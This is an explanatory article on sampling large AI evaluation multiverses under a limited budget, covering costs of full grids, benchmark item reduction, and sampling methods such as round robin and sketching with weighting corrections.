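# Sampling large AI evaluation multiverses on a limited budget

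## What an evaluation multiverse is

An AI evaluation gives a model a set of questions or tasks and scores its outputs. The score depends on both the model and whoever runs the evaluation, who has to decide how to word the instructions, what scenario to put the model in, and who or what marks the answers. Most of these decisions have several defensible options, and choosing differently could produce a different but equally defensible score. An evaluation multiverse is the set of all defensible ways to run and score one evaluation.

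Suppose a team wants to compare 4 language models on 200 questions, called *items*. The team has 20 wordings of the instructions, 5 variants of the scenario and 3 graders. A *grader* turns an output into a score, and can be a person, a program that compares strings, or another language model, called a *judge*. Model, wording, scenario variant and grader are the four *dimensions* of this multiverse, and each value a dimension can take is an *option*. A *specification* combines one option from every dimension, which defines one complete way to run and score the evaluation. Because language models usually produce their outputs with some randomness, the team also runs each item 5 times under the same specification, and each run is a *repeat*.

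That makes 4 × 20 × 5 × 3 = 1,200 specifications. Items and repeats are part of each specification, so they don't raise this count, but they mean that each specification needs 200 × 5 = 1,000 graded answers, or 1,200,000 over the whole multiverse. The models need to produce only a third as many outputs, 400,000, because all three graders can mark the same output. An ordinary write-up would give one score per model, from one wording, one scenario and one grader, so it would cover 4 of the 1,200 specifications.

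### Running every reasonable combination

The name comes from psychology. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen et al., 2016) reexamined a published claim that women's religiosity shifts with fertility over the menstrual cycle, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. The original researchers had reported a p-value of 0.012 for this pattern, well below the usual significance threshold of 0.05. To calculate it from questionnaires, they had to decide which cycle days count as fertile, how to estimate the start of the next period, whether a woman who is "dating" counts as single, and whom to exclude. Steegen et al. listed reasonable alternatives for each decision, many of them from the same research group's other papers, and ran the analysis on all 120 consistent combinations. Seven of the results were significant, as were 88 of 210 in a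 second, larger study.

A multiverse analysis in their sense is meant to show how fragile or robust a result is and which choices it depends on. In the second study, the result depended heavily on how to classify women who were dating one partner. A clearer question on the original form would have removed that dimension, leaving 40 combinations in the first study and 70 in the second. Preregistration, in which researchers commit to an analysis before they see the data, does not serve these purposes. It stops researchers from choosing an analysis by its result, but readers still see only one analysis.

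Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, arrived at nearly the same procedure and added a plot and a statistical test. The analyst runs all reasonable specifications, plots the estimates from lowest to highest, and shows under each one the choices that produced it. Their main example was a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. They found 1,728 reasonable specifications, with estimates ranging from 1 fewer death to 12 more, and 37 of them were significant. To test whether 37 was more than chance would produce, they shuffled the names among the hurricanes 500 times, which removes any real link between name and deaths, and reran every specification on each shuffled data set. At least 37 specifications were significant in 425 of the 500 shuffles, so finding 37 is no evidence of an effect. Another claim, that job applicants with distinctively Black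 names get fewer callbacks, held up better, with 85 of 90 specifications significant in the expected direction.

Steegen et al. ran every specification and offer no procedure for a set too large to run in full. For such sets, Simonsohn and colleagues advise estimating a random subset of "a few thousand specifications", and they don't consider this much of a loss, since data sets are samples too. The advice suits their field. Liu, Althoff and Heer (2023), in *Approximation and Progressive Display of Multiverse Analyses*, put the median size of a multiverse in practice in the thousands, and a computer can run a simple regression almost instantly. But the invented evaluation has fewer than a few thousand specifications in total, and each one takes 1,000 graded answers. A team on a limited budget may be able to run only a hundred specifications or fewer, so how it picks them matters a good deal.

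### Which combinations belong in the set

Crossing every option with every other produces some combinations that make no sense. Liu, Kale and colleagues (2020) give the standard statistical example in their paper on *Boba*, a software tool for writing multiverse analyses. An analyst has to choose a prior (a starting assumption about the quantity to be estimated) only if the model is Bayesian, because frequentist models don't use one. In the fertility study, the full crossing gave 180 combinations, and Steegen et al. removed the 60 that used one measure of cycle length to exclude participants and a different one to estimate when the next period would start.

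Something similar can happen in the invented evaluation. Suppose 2 of the 20 wordings ask for an answer in prose, and one of the graders is a program that looks for a single letter. That grader will mark every prose answer wrong. The clash affects 4 × 2 × 5 × 1 = 40 of the 1,200 specifications and leaves 1,160. If the team kept the 40, their scores of zero would look like ordinary results, but they would lower the mean, set the minimum and make wording look far more influential than it is. A search for the worst case would find only these 40. The team therefore has to remove them before it draws a sample. Otherwise it spends part of its budget on invalid specifications, and removing them later changes the sample's planned make-up.

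Redundant combinations mislead in the other direction, by making results look more certain than they are. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical analyst who averages a billion observations a million times, each time leaving out one observation near the mean. The million specifications agree, but their agreement is meaningless. Twenty wordings that differ only by a comma would have the same problem. The paper also discusses the opposite case, a political-science multiverse of 3.6 billion combinations. The sociologist Katrin Auspurg criticised it for including so many inferior models alongside the sound ones that it overstated how uncertain the results are.

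Linde and colleagues sort options using a scheme from Del Giudice and Gangestad. If two options are equally good measures of the same thing, both belong in the multiverse. If one is better, or the two answer different questions, they should not share a multiverse, and the analyst should drop the worse one or analyse them separately. The analyst should also analyse them separately if nobody knows which is better. Messing (2026) gives a more concrete test for prompt wordings in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. Variants must keep the same task or rubric, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring mode. An instruction to think step by step fails this test, so the team should treat it as a separate design factor.

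The set is still not objective. Short et al. (2026), in *Multicurious*, describe research choices as often defensible "yet rarely grounded in strong theoretical rationale", so two careful teams could draw up different lists. Simonsohn and colleagues accept this. They argue that the method cannot settle a dispute about which analyses are valid, but it can show whether two teams disagree about that or have merely reported different analyses from the same set.

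### Options that stand for others, and options that stand for themselves

The 20 wordings represent all the ways a user or tester might have put the same request, just as the 200 items represent all the questions the team could have asked. Statisticians call such factors random. The 4 models are a fixed factor, because the team wants to know about those models in particular. Messing treats items and wordings as random. He treats models as fixed, including judges, because researchers usually choose a judge deliberately. He also treats as fixed the temperature, which is the setting that controls how much randomness goes into an output. Scenario variants could be either random or fixed, and the team has to say which.

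The distinction matters even after the team has run all 1,200 specifications. Suppose scores vary across wordings with a standard deviation of 3 points. The average over 20 wordings then has a standard error of about 3/√20 ≈ 0.7 points as an estimate for wordings in general, and only more wordings would reduce it. The 4 models add no such error, because they are all the models the team set out to cover.

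This generously assumes that the 20 wordings resemble a random draw from the population of wordings, when they are the ones the team happened to think of. Simonsohn and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their own lists, since nobody thinks of every valid option in one sitting.

### What a reader may want to know

A multiverse holds many scores, and a reader wants some particular fact about them. The quantity that a study sets out to estimate is its *estimand*. For any one model in the invented evaluation there are 20 × 5 × 3 = 300 specifications, and the common estimands are these:

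| Estimand | What it is in the invented evaluation |
|---|---|
| Mean | The average score of a model over its 300 specifications |
| Quantile | For example the 10th percentile: the score that the model beats in about 270 of the 300 |
| Range | The model's highest score minus its lowest |
| Influence of a dimension | How far the average moves between options, such as between the three graders, each averaged over 100 specifications |
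| Reversal | Whether any of the 300 combinations of wording, scenario and grader puts model B ahead, when the overall result puts model A ahead |

The mean is the score you would expect if you picked one of the 300 at random, with equal chances. Equal chances are an assumption, and a team that thinks some wordings are more typical of real use may want to give them more weight. Liu, Althoff and Heer's sampling methods target the mean and the influence of each decision. Measuring influence as an average over options can hide an *interaction*, in which the effect of one option depends on another. For example, a wording might lower a model's score by ten points under one grader and have no effect under the other two.

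These estimands can support different conclusions from the same data. In the hurricane study, 1,704 of 1,728 estimates had the predicted sign, so the typical direction was clear. But the other 24 came from reasonable specifications that reversed the sign, and only 37 estimates were significant. The estimands also differ in how well a sample can estimate them. A modest random subset usually gives a fair idea of the mean, but if exactly one of the 300 combinations reverses the ranking of two models, a random 30 of them will miss it nine times in ten.

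### How far the choices move a conclusion

The most direct evidence from language models concerns text annotation, where researchers have a model label thousands of texts (for hate speech, say, or stance on climate policy) and then test a hypothesis on the labels. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) varied the model and the prompt and checked which conclusions changed. According to Messing's summary, 31% of the hypotheses tested with annotations from state-of-the-art models led to a wrong conclusion, and a malicious researcher could have reversed the sign of 68% of the significant effects by choosing the configuration. The first percentage estimates how often conclusions are wrong as models and prompts vary, while the second estimates how often a deliberate search could find a configuration that reverses a significant effect.

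Baumann and colleagues also report that, with a free choice of model and prompt, at least one configuration led to a wrong conclusion in 96.3% of cases, and at least one led to the right conclusion in 98.9%. Restricting the choice to the top models lowers these figures to 66.5% and 95.1%. Better models therefore help, but in most cases some configurations still led to the right conclusion and others to a wrong one.

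Some evaluations are less sensitive. Messing found that accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. A team cannot tell how sensitive its evaluation is without running at least part of its multiverse.

Linde and colleagues ran one in full, with 960 combinations. They started from a study by Birkenmaier and Lechner, who had used the language model Deepseek-V3 to detect signs of "communion" (roughly, warmth towards others) in the public statements of German politicians, and who found more of it on the left. Linde and colleagues varied the following:

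- the classifier: 24 set-ups that prompt a language model, 16 support vector machines (an older machine-learning method) and 12 fine-tuned encoders (smaller language models trained for the task)
- the mix of labels in the training data, with 2 options
- whether to count weak verbal cues as well as strong ones, with 2 options
- the sample of sentences, with 3 options
- the statistical model, with 2 options

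Crossing all of these options gives 1,248 combinations, but 288 of them are exact duplicates because the prompted models do not use the training data. Removing the duplicates leaves 960 combinations, of which 2 × 2 × (16 + 12) × 3 × 2 = 672 are for the trained classifiers and 2 × 24 × 3 × 2 = 288 are for the prompted models.

Most estimates pointed in the same direction as the original finding. The choice of classifier accounted for most of the spread, and two of the language models, Gemma3 and LLaMA3, gave consistently much lower estimates than the rest. When the sample was 300 sentences from each party, most estimates crossed zero. That sample had 2,100 sentences, compared with 15,000 in the original, so some of the change probably reflects lower precision rather than a different answer. Linde and colleagues reported the two statistical models separately because they estimate different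 quantities.

They also counted failures, which published studies rarely do. One encoder failed completely in 36 cases. In every set-up, the language model Teuken gave no usable label for more than half of the texts. The missing labels were spread unevenly across the parties. Since a party's position is the variable under test, a classifier that fails more often on one party's sentences can bias the result without anyone noticing. An evaluation team faces the same problem when a grader cannot parse some models' answers, and it needs a rule for such cases before it starts.

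Linde and colleagues left Deepseek-V3 and GPT-4o out of this full run, although the original study had tried both, because they consider results from proprietary models that they cannot host themselves impossible to reproduce. The specification that Birkenmaier and Lechner published is not among the 960.

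## What the full grid costs

The cost of running a whole multiverse has three parts:

cost = (outputs × price per output) + (gradings × price per grading) + training

For the invented evaluation, this means 400,000 outputs, 1,200,000 gradings and no training. An evaluation requires training only when the team has to build a model before it can score anything. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives the example of The Well, a collection of scientific simulations on which researchers compare neural network designs. Testing one new design takes 80 training runs (16 datasets at 5 learning rates each) of 12 hours on a high-end GPU. That takes 960 GPU-hours and costs about $2,400, and repeating everything with a second random seed would double both figures.

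The formula leaves out work that a team does once per item, such as writing a marking scheme. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) counts this work separately for coding tasks, and reports an average cost of $0.293 per task for writing a rubric with a language model and grading 16 attempts against it. These one-off costs matter little in a large multiverse because every specification shares them.

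### What an output costs

An *agent* is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. One complete attempt at a task is a *rollout*. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 rollouts with 9 models on 9 benchmarks, which cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. If the items in the invented evaluation were agent tasks at that price, its 400,000 outputs would cost about $736,000, not including grading.

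Short question-answering is far cheaper. Providers charge by the token, a chunk of text somewhat shorter than a word. If each question takes 500 tokens and each answer 200, then at the list prices Kapoor and colleagues recorded in September 2025, 400,000 answers would cost about $9,000 from Claude Opus 4.1, $1,050 from GPT-5 and $52 from Gemini 2.0 Flash. These prices are a year old and may have changed (the price of OpenAI's o3 had already fallen by 80% since its release). Providers also bill for the text a model produces while reasoning, so long reasoning could multiply these costs. Even so, the agent version costs hundreds of times more than short question-answering with GPT-5.

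With answers this short, grading can cost more than generation. Suppose one of the three graders is a string-matching program that costs almost nothing, and the other two are judges that read 1,000 tokens and write 100 for each answer. At the GPT-5 price, the judges' 800,000 gradings cost $1,800, bringing the total for the full grid to about $2,850.

The average of $1.84 is only a rough guide, because prices vary so much between models and between *scaffolds*, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. On a web-browsing benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues paid $171 for one pairing of model and scaffold and $1,577 for another, though their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. They skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on that benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, calculated the cost per task from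 the leaderboard's records, and on one coding benchmark it ranged from $0.08 to $32.00. Each model in the invented evaluation produces 100,000 outputs, so a model at the bottom of that range would add $8,000 to the bill and one at the top would add $3.2 million, which could be more than the rest of the grid combined.

The records can also be wrong if they leave out the discount providers give on text they have recently processed. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) found one leaderboard run with a published cost of $489.29 and a reconstructed cost of $41.76. A team would do better to run a few dozen of its own tasks and check the invoice before budgeting for a full grid.

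Researchers sometimes run grids this large. *Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026) covers more than 470,000 rollouts of agents that control robots, which cost over $120,000 in model fees and used 28,000 GPU-hours. At the $2.50 per GPU-hour that Hugging Face assumes, the fees and GPU time together cost roughly $0.40 per rollout. At that price, the invented grid would cost $160,000.

Repeats multiply all of these costs. Kapoor and colleagues ran each configuration once, and Hugging Face calculates that eight runs of each would have raised the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. In the invented evaluation, going from five repeats to one would cut the cost of generation from $736,000 to about $147,000. Whether the other four repeats are worth the money depends on how much the scores vary from run to run.

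### Which dimensions are cheap to extend

A new grader can score outputs that the team has already stored. A new wording, scenario variant, model or repeat needs new outputs, and the number depends on the rest of the grid:

| Addition to the grid | New outputs | New gradings | Generation cost at $1.84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more item | 2,000 | 6,000 | $3,680 |
| One more wording | 20,000 | 60,000 | $36,800 |
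| One more scenario variant | 80,000 | 240,000 | $147,200 |
| One more repeat | 80,000 | 240,000 | $147,200 |
| One more model | 100,000 | 300,000 | $184,000 |
| One more grader | 0 | 400,000 | $0 |

Adding a scenario variant takes four times as many runs as adding a wording, because the team has to run a new variant with all 20 wordings but a new wording with only 5 scenario variants.

As the last row suggests, adding a grader is often inexpensive. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. It estimates that a 12-hour rollout with OpenAI's o1 costs $400 per paper and that grading it with the smaller o3-mini costs $66. For all 20 papers, the rollouts cost $8,000 and the grading $1,320, so a second judge at the same price would add about 14% to the total.

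But grading can cost more than the rollout, depending on the judge. In the same study, grading one paper cost $8 with GPT-4o-mini, $120 with GPT-4o and $830 with o1, which was more than twice the price of the rollout. The o1 judge had an F1 score (a measure of agreement with human graders, where 1 is perfect) of 0.84, barely above o3-mini's 0.83. GPT-4o-mini scored only 0.59. A team that wanted to test whether its conclusion holds under different judges would have to pay for judges like these, including some that are poor value as graders.

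Prices also vary between whole grading systems. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared four of them on 24 rollouts of investment-banking tasks. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, their own system was about as accurate as the best of the other three and cost a fifth as much. They stopped a run of one of the others early because it was too expensive. Each rollout had about 100 criteria, and checking one could mean opening a spreadsheet and tracing its formulas.

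In the invented evaluation, adding a fourth grader means scoring 400,000 outputs, while adding a 21st wording means running 20,000 new rollouts for a total of $36,800. The grader is the more expensive addition if each grading costs more than about 9 cents, ignoring the cost of grading the new rollouts.

Regrading also depends on what the team kept. A multiple-choice question can be regraded from the answer alone, but for an agent task, a later grader may need the full log and every file the agent produced. Dücker and colleagues stored both, so they could compare a grader that reads only the log with others that open the files. If a team saves only the final message, it will have to pay to run the agent again.

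### Fewer items in each specification

Besides leaving out some specifications, a team can run the rest on fewer items. This works very well for *static* benchmarks, in which a model answers each question once without using tools.

Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, studied HELM, a benchmark with about 65,000 examples. Evaluating a single model on it could cost over $10,000. They took the published results of 37 models, randomly resampled the benchmark 1,000 times at various sizes, and checked how often the ranking changed. The ranking was nearly the same with a tenth of the examples as with all of them, and with 1/400 of the examples the models still fell into the same small groups.

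Perlitz and colleagues built these findings into a procedure called Flash-HELM, which first runs every model with little computation and then uses more only on those that appear to be near the top. It cut computation by a factor of up to 200 with minor changes to the ranking. The changes were minor partly because the full ranking was never very precise. Models in neighbouring places often swapped even when the benchmark was kept at its full size.

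The savings came from dropping examples. Dropping whole "scenarios", HELM's word for groups of datasets that test one kind of task, made the ranking much less reliable. Even with all 16 scenarios, another equally valid set of 16 could well have produced a different winner. Examples from the same dataset tend to give redundant information about a model, unlike examples from different datasets. Perlitz and colleagues therefore advise covering as many prompts, examples and other sources of variation as possible, instead of running every combination of a few.

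Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, went further by choosing the examples carefully. On MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions, they estimated a new model's accuracy from 100 questions with an average error of under 2 percentage points. A random sample of 100 questions would have a standard error of up to 5 points.

Their simpler method starts from a table of which earlier models answered which questions correctly. It groups questions that the same models tend to get right and picks one "anchor" question from each group. An anchor whose group contains 3% of the questions counts for 3% of the estimated score. The estimate goes wrong when a new model has different strengths from the earlier ones, as a model trained for one specialist field might.

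A second method uses item response theory, which testing organisations developed for human exams. It gives every question a difficulty β and a set of weights α for the abilities it requires, and gives every model a set of abilities θ. The probability of a correct answer is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^(β − α·θ))

The 100 observed answers are enough to estimate the new model's θ, and the formula uses θ to predict its answers to the other questions. In the basic version of this method, the observed answers make up only 100/14,000 = 0.7% of the estimated score, and predictions make up the rest. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the questions that were hard for the old models are also hard for the new one.

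### Why agent benchmarks shrink less

Ndzomga tried to do the same for eight agent benchmarks. His rule keeps only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents passed, because a task that every agent passes or every agent fails doesn't help rank them. In item response theory, the information a task gives about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of passing. That product is 0.25 for a task that half the agents pass, 0.21 at 30% or 70%, and about 0.05 at 95%.

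The filter removed between 44% and 70% of the tasks, which Hugging Face estimates makes a benchmark roughly 2 to 3.5 times cheaper. Larger savings are difficult for several reasons. These benchmarks had only 45 to 307 tasks, while static benchmarks have thousands of questions. An agent's success on one task was also a poor predictor of its success on another. The average correlation between tasks was between 0.03 and 0.30, depending on the benchmark, so few tasks could stand in for others. Performance also depends on the scaffold, and a subset chosen with one scaffold may not suit another. Picking tasks at random was risky because the results varied with the draw. With 20 of the 50 tasks in a small coding benchmark, the correlation between the reduced ranking and the full one ranged from 0.70 to 0.98.

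Reductions can exceed the range of 2 to 3.5 times. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes a subset of 40 tasks, five from each of eight areas, that needs 17% of the full evaluation's runs, a nearly sixfold reduction. The subset ranked 24 systems in almost the same order as the full evaluation. Reductions on static benchmarks are still much larger.

If these savings carried over to the invented evaluation, using a hundredth of the items would cut the cost of the question-answering grid from $2,850 to about $30, but leave only two of the 200 items. The agent grid would still cost about $210,000 after a 3.5-fold cut. Methods that choose items from past results assume that an item stays about as hard as it was, but in a multiverse, a new wording or a stricter grader could change that.

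Another way to save money is to make each item easier to run. Starace and colleagues offer a version of PaperBench that checks an agent's code without running it, which they expect to halve the cost of the rollouts and cut grading costs to $10 per paper. But o1's scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48, so the cheaper version partly measures something else.

### When the ranking survives and the conclusion does not

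All of these savings assume the reader wants a ranking, or at most an average. In Ndzomga's tests, predictions of agents' scores held up less well than predictions of their ranking. When he picked the best selection method for each benchmark, the rank correlation stayed between 0.90 and 0.96 across all his tests. R², which measures how well predicted scores match actual ones (1 is perfect), fell from 0.90 to 0.65 when the agents used an unfamiliar scaffold, and to 0.54 when he held out a random fifth of the agents. Ndzomga says not to use his filter for claims about absolute capability.

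Safety claims are often absolute. A decision to release model A may depend on whether it complies with harmful requests at all, not just on whether it complies less often than model B. Suppose the four models comply on 2, 50, 100 and 150 of the 200 items. A random sample of 20 items would usually put them in the right order, but about 81% of the time it would miss both of the first model's failures, and that model would appear never to comply.

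A filter for medium difficulty makes this worse, because it removes the items that systems rarely fail. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates*, at least 95% of the systems passed each of 28 tasks, and 26 of those tasks tested whether a system resists unsafe pressure or reports misconduct. Ndzomga's rule would drop all 26. The ranking would hardly change, since nearly every system passes them, but the evaluation could no longer show which systems had failed those tasks. The 40-task subset avoids this by taking five tasks from every area. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) treats estimating an agent's success rate and finding its failures early as separate aims for choosing tasks, which seems right because a set of items that serves one aim can be useless for the other.

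El Kady, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation*, tested directly whether cheaper evaluation changes conclusions about social bias. They ran three open models on about 2,000 text questions from BBQ, a test for stereotyped answers, and about 2,000 questions about images from a companion test, BBQ-V. They then compared the full evaluation with several cheaper ones:

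- **Larger batches**, in which the computer processes more questions at once, changed accuracy by at most 0.35 percentage points and saved energy in five of the six pairings of model and test.
- **8-bit precision**, which stores the model's numbers more coarsely to save memory, changed accuracy by at most 0.75 points but used 1.8 to 4.3 times as much energy.
- **4-bit precision** lowered accuracy in five of the six pairings, by between 2.4 and 7.1 points.
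- **Subsets** saved energy almost exactly in proportion to the questions removed.

Some large changes don't show up in the averages. At 4-bit precision, Google's Gemma model lost 14.4 points on BBQ questions that contain enough information to answer, and hardly changed on those that don't. The two Qwen models lost most of their accuracy on the questions without enough information, where the right answer is to say so. Gemma's bias score on BBQ improved from 2.84 to 2.24 (lower is better), even though its overall accuracy fell by 7 points. Someone who looked only at the bias score would have concluded that 4-bit precision had made the model fairer.

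El Kady and colleagues drew five subsets at half size and five at about an eighth. They measured accuracy, the share of biased answers and the quality of reasoning, and in all 18 comparisons the results varied more between the smaller subsets. Their significance test (p < 0.00001) treats the comparisons as independent, although they share models and questions. Greater variation is also expected, because simple random sampling would make the spread about 2.6 times larger at the smaller size. The amount of the increase is more useful to know, and for the larger Qwen model on BBQ-V, the standard deviation of accuracy between subsets rose from 0.8 points to 2.9.

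Small subsets can give consistent but inaccurate scores. Gemma scored 91.8% on the full BBQ set but averaged 94.1% on the smallest subsets, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The five subsets overlapped, so their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, and comparing them with one another would not have revealed the error. El Kady and colleagues used one fixed judge for the bias and reasoning scores, so they can't say whether a different judge would have found the same changes.

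El Kady and colleagues recommend keeping the full benchmark for final claims. In the invented agent evaluation, running all 200 items with five repeats under one combination of model, wording and scenario variant would cost about $1,840 before grading. A team could afford this for a handful of the 400 combinations and use the results to check for errors in those from its reduced set of items.

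## Random and stratified sampling of specifications

A team that can run only some of the 1,200 specifications could choose them by judgement, but it couldn't tell how far they differ from the rest. Short et al. also warn that unsystematic selection can favour specifications the team expects to give the result it wants. Random sampling lets the team calculate each specification's *inclusion probability*, the chance that the sampling scheme picks it. The team can then use these probabilities to estimate results for the whole multiverse from the sample.

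Liu and colleagues compared uniform sampling, round robin and sketching as ways to draw specifications. None of these methods uses the scores, so a team can fix the order of its runs before it has any results.

### How each method draws

Uniform sampling gives every specification the same chance of being chosen. The team numbers the specifications from 1 to 1,200, draws a number at random, runs that specification, and draws again from those that remain. With only 32 draws, each of the 20 wordings has a 19% chance of not appearing, so the sample misses about 4 of them on average.

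Round robin fills these gaps. It is a kind of *stratified sampling*, which guarantees each chosen group a set share of the draws. Here the groups are the options, and one round works like this:

1. Take one option of one dimension, such as the first model.
2. List the specifications that use this option and are not yet in the sample.
3. Draw one of them at random and add it to the sample. If none remain, move on.
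4. Do the same for every other option of that dimension, and then for every option of every other dimension.

In the invented evaluation, one round takes 4 + 20 + 5 + 3 = 32 draws, one for each option. The first draw fixes model A and selects the rest at random, for example wording 14, scenario variant 2 and grader 3. The next three draws do the same for models B, C and D. The next 20 draws each fix one wording, and the last 8 each fix one scenario variant or grader, again with the rest selected at random. Every option has now appeared at least once. Each grader has appeared about 11 times on average, because every draw uses one of the three. After three rounds, or 96 draws, every option has appeared at least three times. Uniform sampling would need about 135 draws on average to achieve this.

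Sketching favours the specifications that would reveal most about a simple model of the scores:

1. Write each specification as a row of 32 zeros and ones, with one column per option. Each row has four ones.
2. Assume that a score is the sum of four effects (of the model, wording, scenario variant and grader) plus an error.
3. Calculate the *leverage* of each row, which is how far the fitted score for that specification would move if its observed score rose by one point.
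4. Draw specifications with probabilities proportional to their leverage.

If X is the table with one row per specification and X = UΛVᵀ is its singular value decomposition, the leverage of row i is the i-th diagonal entry of UUᵀ. A specification has high leverage when it uses an option that few others use, because the estimated effect of that option then depends heavily on that specification's score. Liu and colleagues expect the additive model to be wrong in most cases, but they use it because a large estimated effect may still point to an influential dimension.

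On the full grid of 1,200 specifications, every option of a dimension appears equally often, so every specification has the same leverage and sketching amounts to uniform sampling. Round robin also gives every specification the same chance of selection, but it guarantees coverage. The three methods give different chances only when invalid combinations make some options rarer than others.

### Repairing the average

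Suppose a team has one model, nine wordings and two graders. A judge can mark answers to all nine wordings, but a string-matching program works with only one of them, so there are ten valid specifications. If the model scores 80 under the judge with every wording and 50 under the program, the true mean over the multiverse is (9 × 80 + 50)/10 = 77.

If the team draws one specification for each grader, it gets scores of 80 and 50. Their plain average is 65, which is 12 points too low because the program's specification makes up half the sample but only a tenth of the multiverse. Sketching with the grader as the only dimension has the same problem. The program's specification has a leverage of 1 and each of the others has 1/9, so the first draw has an even chance of picking the program.

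Liu and colleagues want this oversampling, because a rare option may turn out to be influential and uniform sampling could easily miss it. To get the mean right, they weight each result by the inverse of its inclusion probability. If yᵢ is the score of specification i and πᵢ is its inclusion probability, the estimate is

mean = Σ(yᵢ/πᵢ) / Σ(1/πᵢ)

The program's specification was certain to enter the sample, so its weight is 1. The judge's specification had a 1/9 chance of entering, so its weight is 9. The estimate is (9 × 80 + 1 × 50)/(9 + 1) = 77, which is correct. Liu and colleagues divide by the number of draws instead of the sum of the weights, which works only if the selection probabilities add up to 1 over the whole multiverse.

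Weighting removes the bias, but it also magnifies the effect of chance. If scores under the judge varied and the team happened to draw a specification that scored 70, that single result would still count as nine specifications, and the estimate would fall to 68.

With several dimensions, a specification can enter a round-robin sample through any of its options. Take the version of the invented evaluation with 1,160 valid specifications, where the string-matching grader cannot mark the two wordings that ask for prose. A specification with a prose wording and a judge shares its model with 290 specifications (counting itself), its wording with 40, its scenario variant with 232 and its grader with 400. Its chance of entering in one round is therefore

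π = 1 − (1 − 1/290)(1 − 1/40)(1 − 1/232)(1 − 1/400) ≈ 3.5%

For an ordinary wording, 1/60 replaces 1/40, which gives a chance of 2.7%. Prose wordings make up 6.9% of this multiverse but about 8.8% of the draws. If they lowered scores by 10 points, the plain average would be only about 0.2 points too low, so the correction matters much less here than in the ten-specification example.

This formula treats the draws as independent and covers only one round. For a longer sample, the team needs the probability that each specification enters the sample in any round. Once the team has run all ten specifications in the small example, every inclusion probability is 1 and the plain average is exact. Keeping the old weights of 9 and 1 would instead give 79.6. The team can estimate the right probabilities by simulating the whole drawing procedure 100,000 times and counting how many of the simulated samples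 include each specification, which takes no model runs.

Liu and colleagues tested their correction over 200 random runs. The uncorrected averages from round robin and sketching were well off the true mean. The correction reduced their errors to about the same size as those of uniform sampling. A team that wants only the mean can therefore use uniform sampling and skip the weights. The reason to use round robin or sketching is to learn how much each dimension influences the results.

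### Measuring the influence of a dimension

If the choice of grader makes no difference, the scores under each grader should have roughly the same distribution. Liu and colleagues measure departures from this with the *k-sample Anderson–Darling test*, where k is the number of options. It compares the distribution under each option with the distribution in the whole sample:

A² = Σᵢ (nᵢ/N) Σⱼ [Fᵢ(zⱼ) − F(zⱼ)]² / [F(zⱼ)(1 − F(zⱼ))]

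N is the number of specifications in the sample, and nᵢ is the number that use option i. The zⱼ are the observed scores except the highest. Fᵢ(z) is the share of option i's specifications that score z or less, and F(z) is the same share for the whole sample.

Suppose 60% of one grader's specifications score 70 or less, compared with 40% of the whole sample. This gap of 0.2 contributes 0.04/(0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 0.17 to the inner sum. The same gap near the bottom of the range, with 25% for the grader and 5% overall, contributes 0.04/(0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 0.84. The test therefore gives extra weight to differences among unusually low or high scores. Liu and colleagues standardise the result so they can compare a dimension with 3 options to one with 20.

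They considered three alternatives:

- **The F-test** compares the average score under each option with the variation around those averages.
- **The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test** looks for the largest gap between two distributions.
- **Linear regression** estimates an effect for each option and treats large effects as a sign of influence.

Liu and colleagues tested all four measures on artificial data where they knew the right answer. When they gave a dimension with no influence more options, its score rose under the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and linear regression. In the invented evaluation, those two measures could make wording look more influential than the grader just because there are 20 wordings and 3 graders. They also ranked the influential dimensions incorrectly in more than half of the data sets, while the F-test and the Anderson–Darling test ranked them correctly in nearly all.

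The F-test could not reliably tell options apart when their distributions had the same mean and standard deviation but different shapes. This matters for an evaluation in which one judge gives middling scores throughout and another gives mostly high scores with a few very low ones, since their averages could be equal. Only the Anderson–Darling test did well in all three comparisons.

### How much of the multiverse each method needed

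Liu and colleagues then tested the sampling methods on six multiverses. Five were artificial, and one came from a project in which many teams analysed the same data on women's participation in scholarly debates. They ran each method 200 times with different random seeds, adding specifications until the sample met three conditions:

- The influence scores had a correlation above 0.95 with the scores from the full multiverse.
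- The influential dimensions were in exactly the right order.
- Every option had appeared at least three times, which the Anderson–Darling test needs to work reasonably well.

The table gives the average share of the multiverse that each method needed in three of the six:

| Multiverse | Round robin | Sketching | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, with one influential option that is fairly rare | 9.5% | 9.4% | 20.2% |
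| Artificial, with a 50-option dimension | 18.4% | 41.6% | 48.0% |
| Real, with 2,977 specifications | 9.7% | 10.4% | 16.2% |

Round robin did especially well on the 50-option dimension. Half of those options were rare, including all five that affected the outcome, and uniform sampling took a long time to collect three examples of each. Part of round robin's lead comes from the third condition, which favors a method designed to cover every option.

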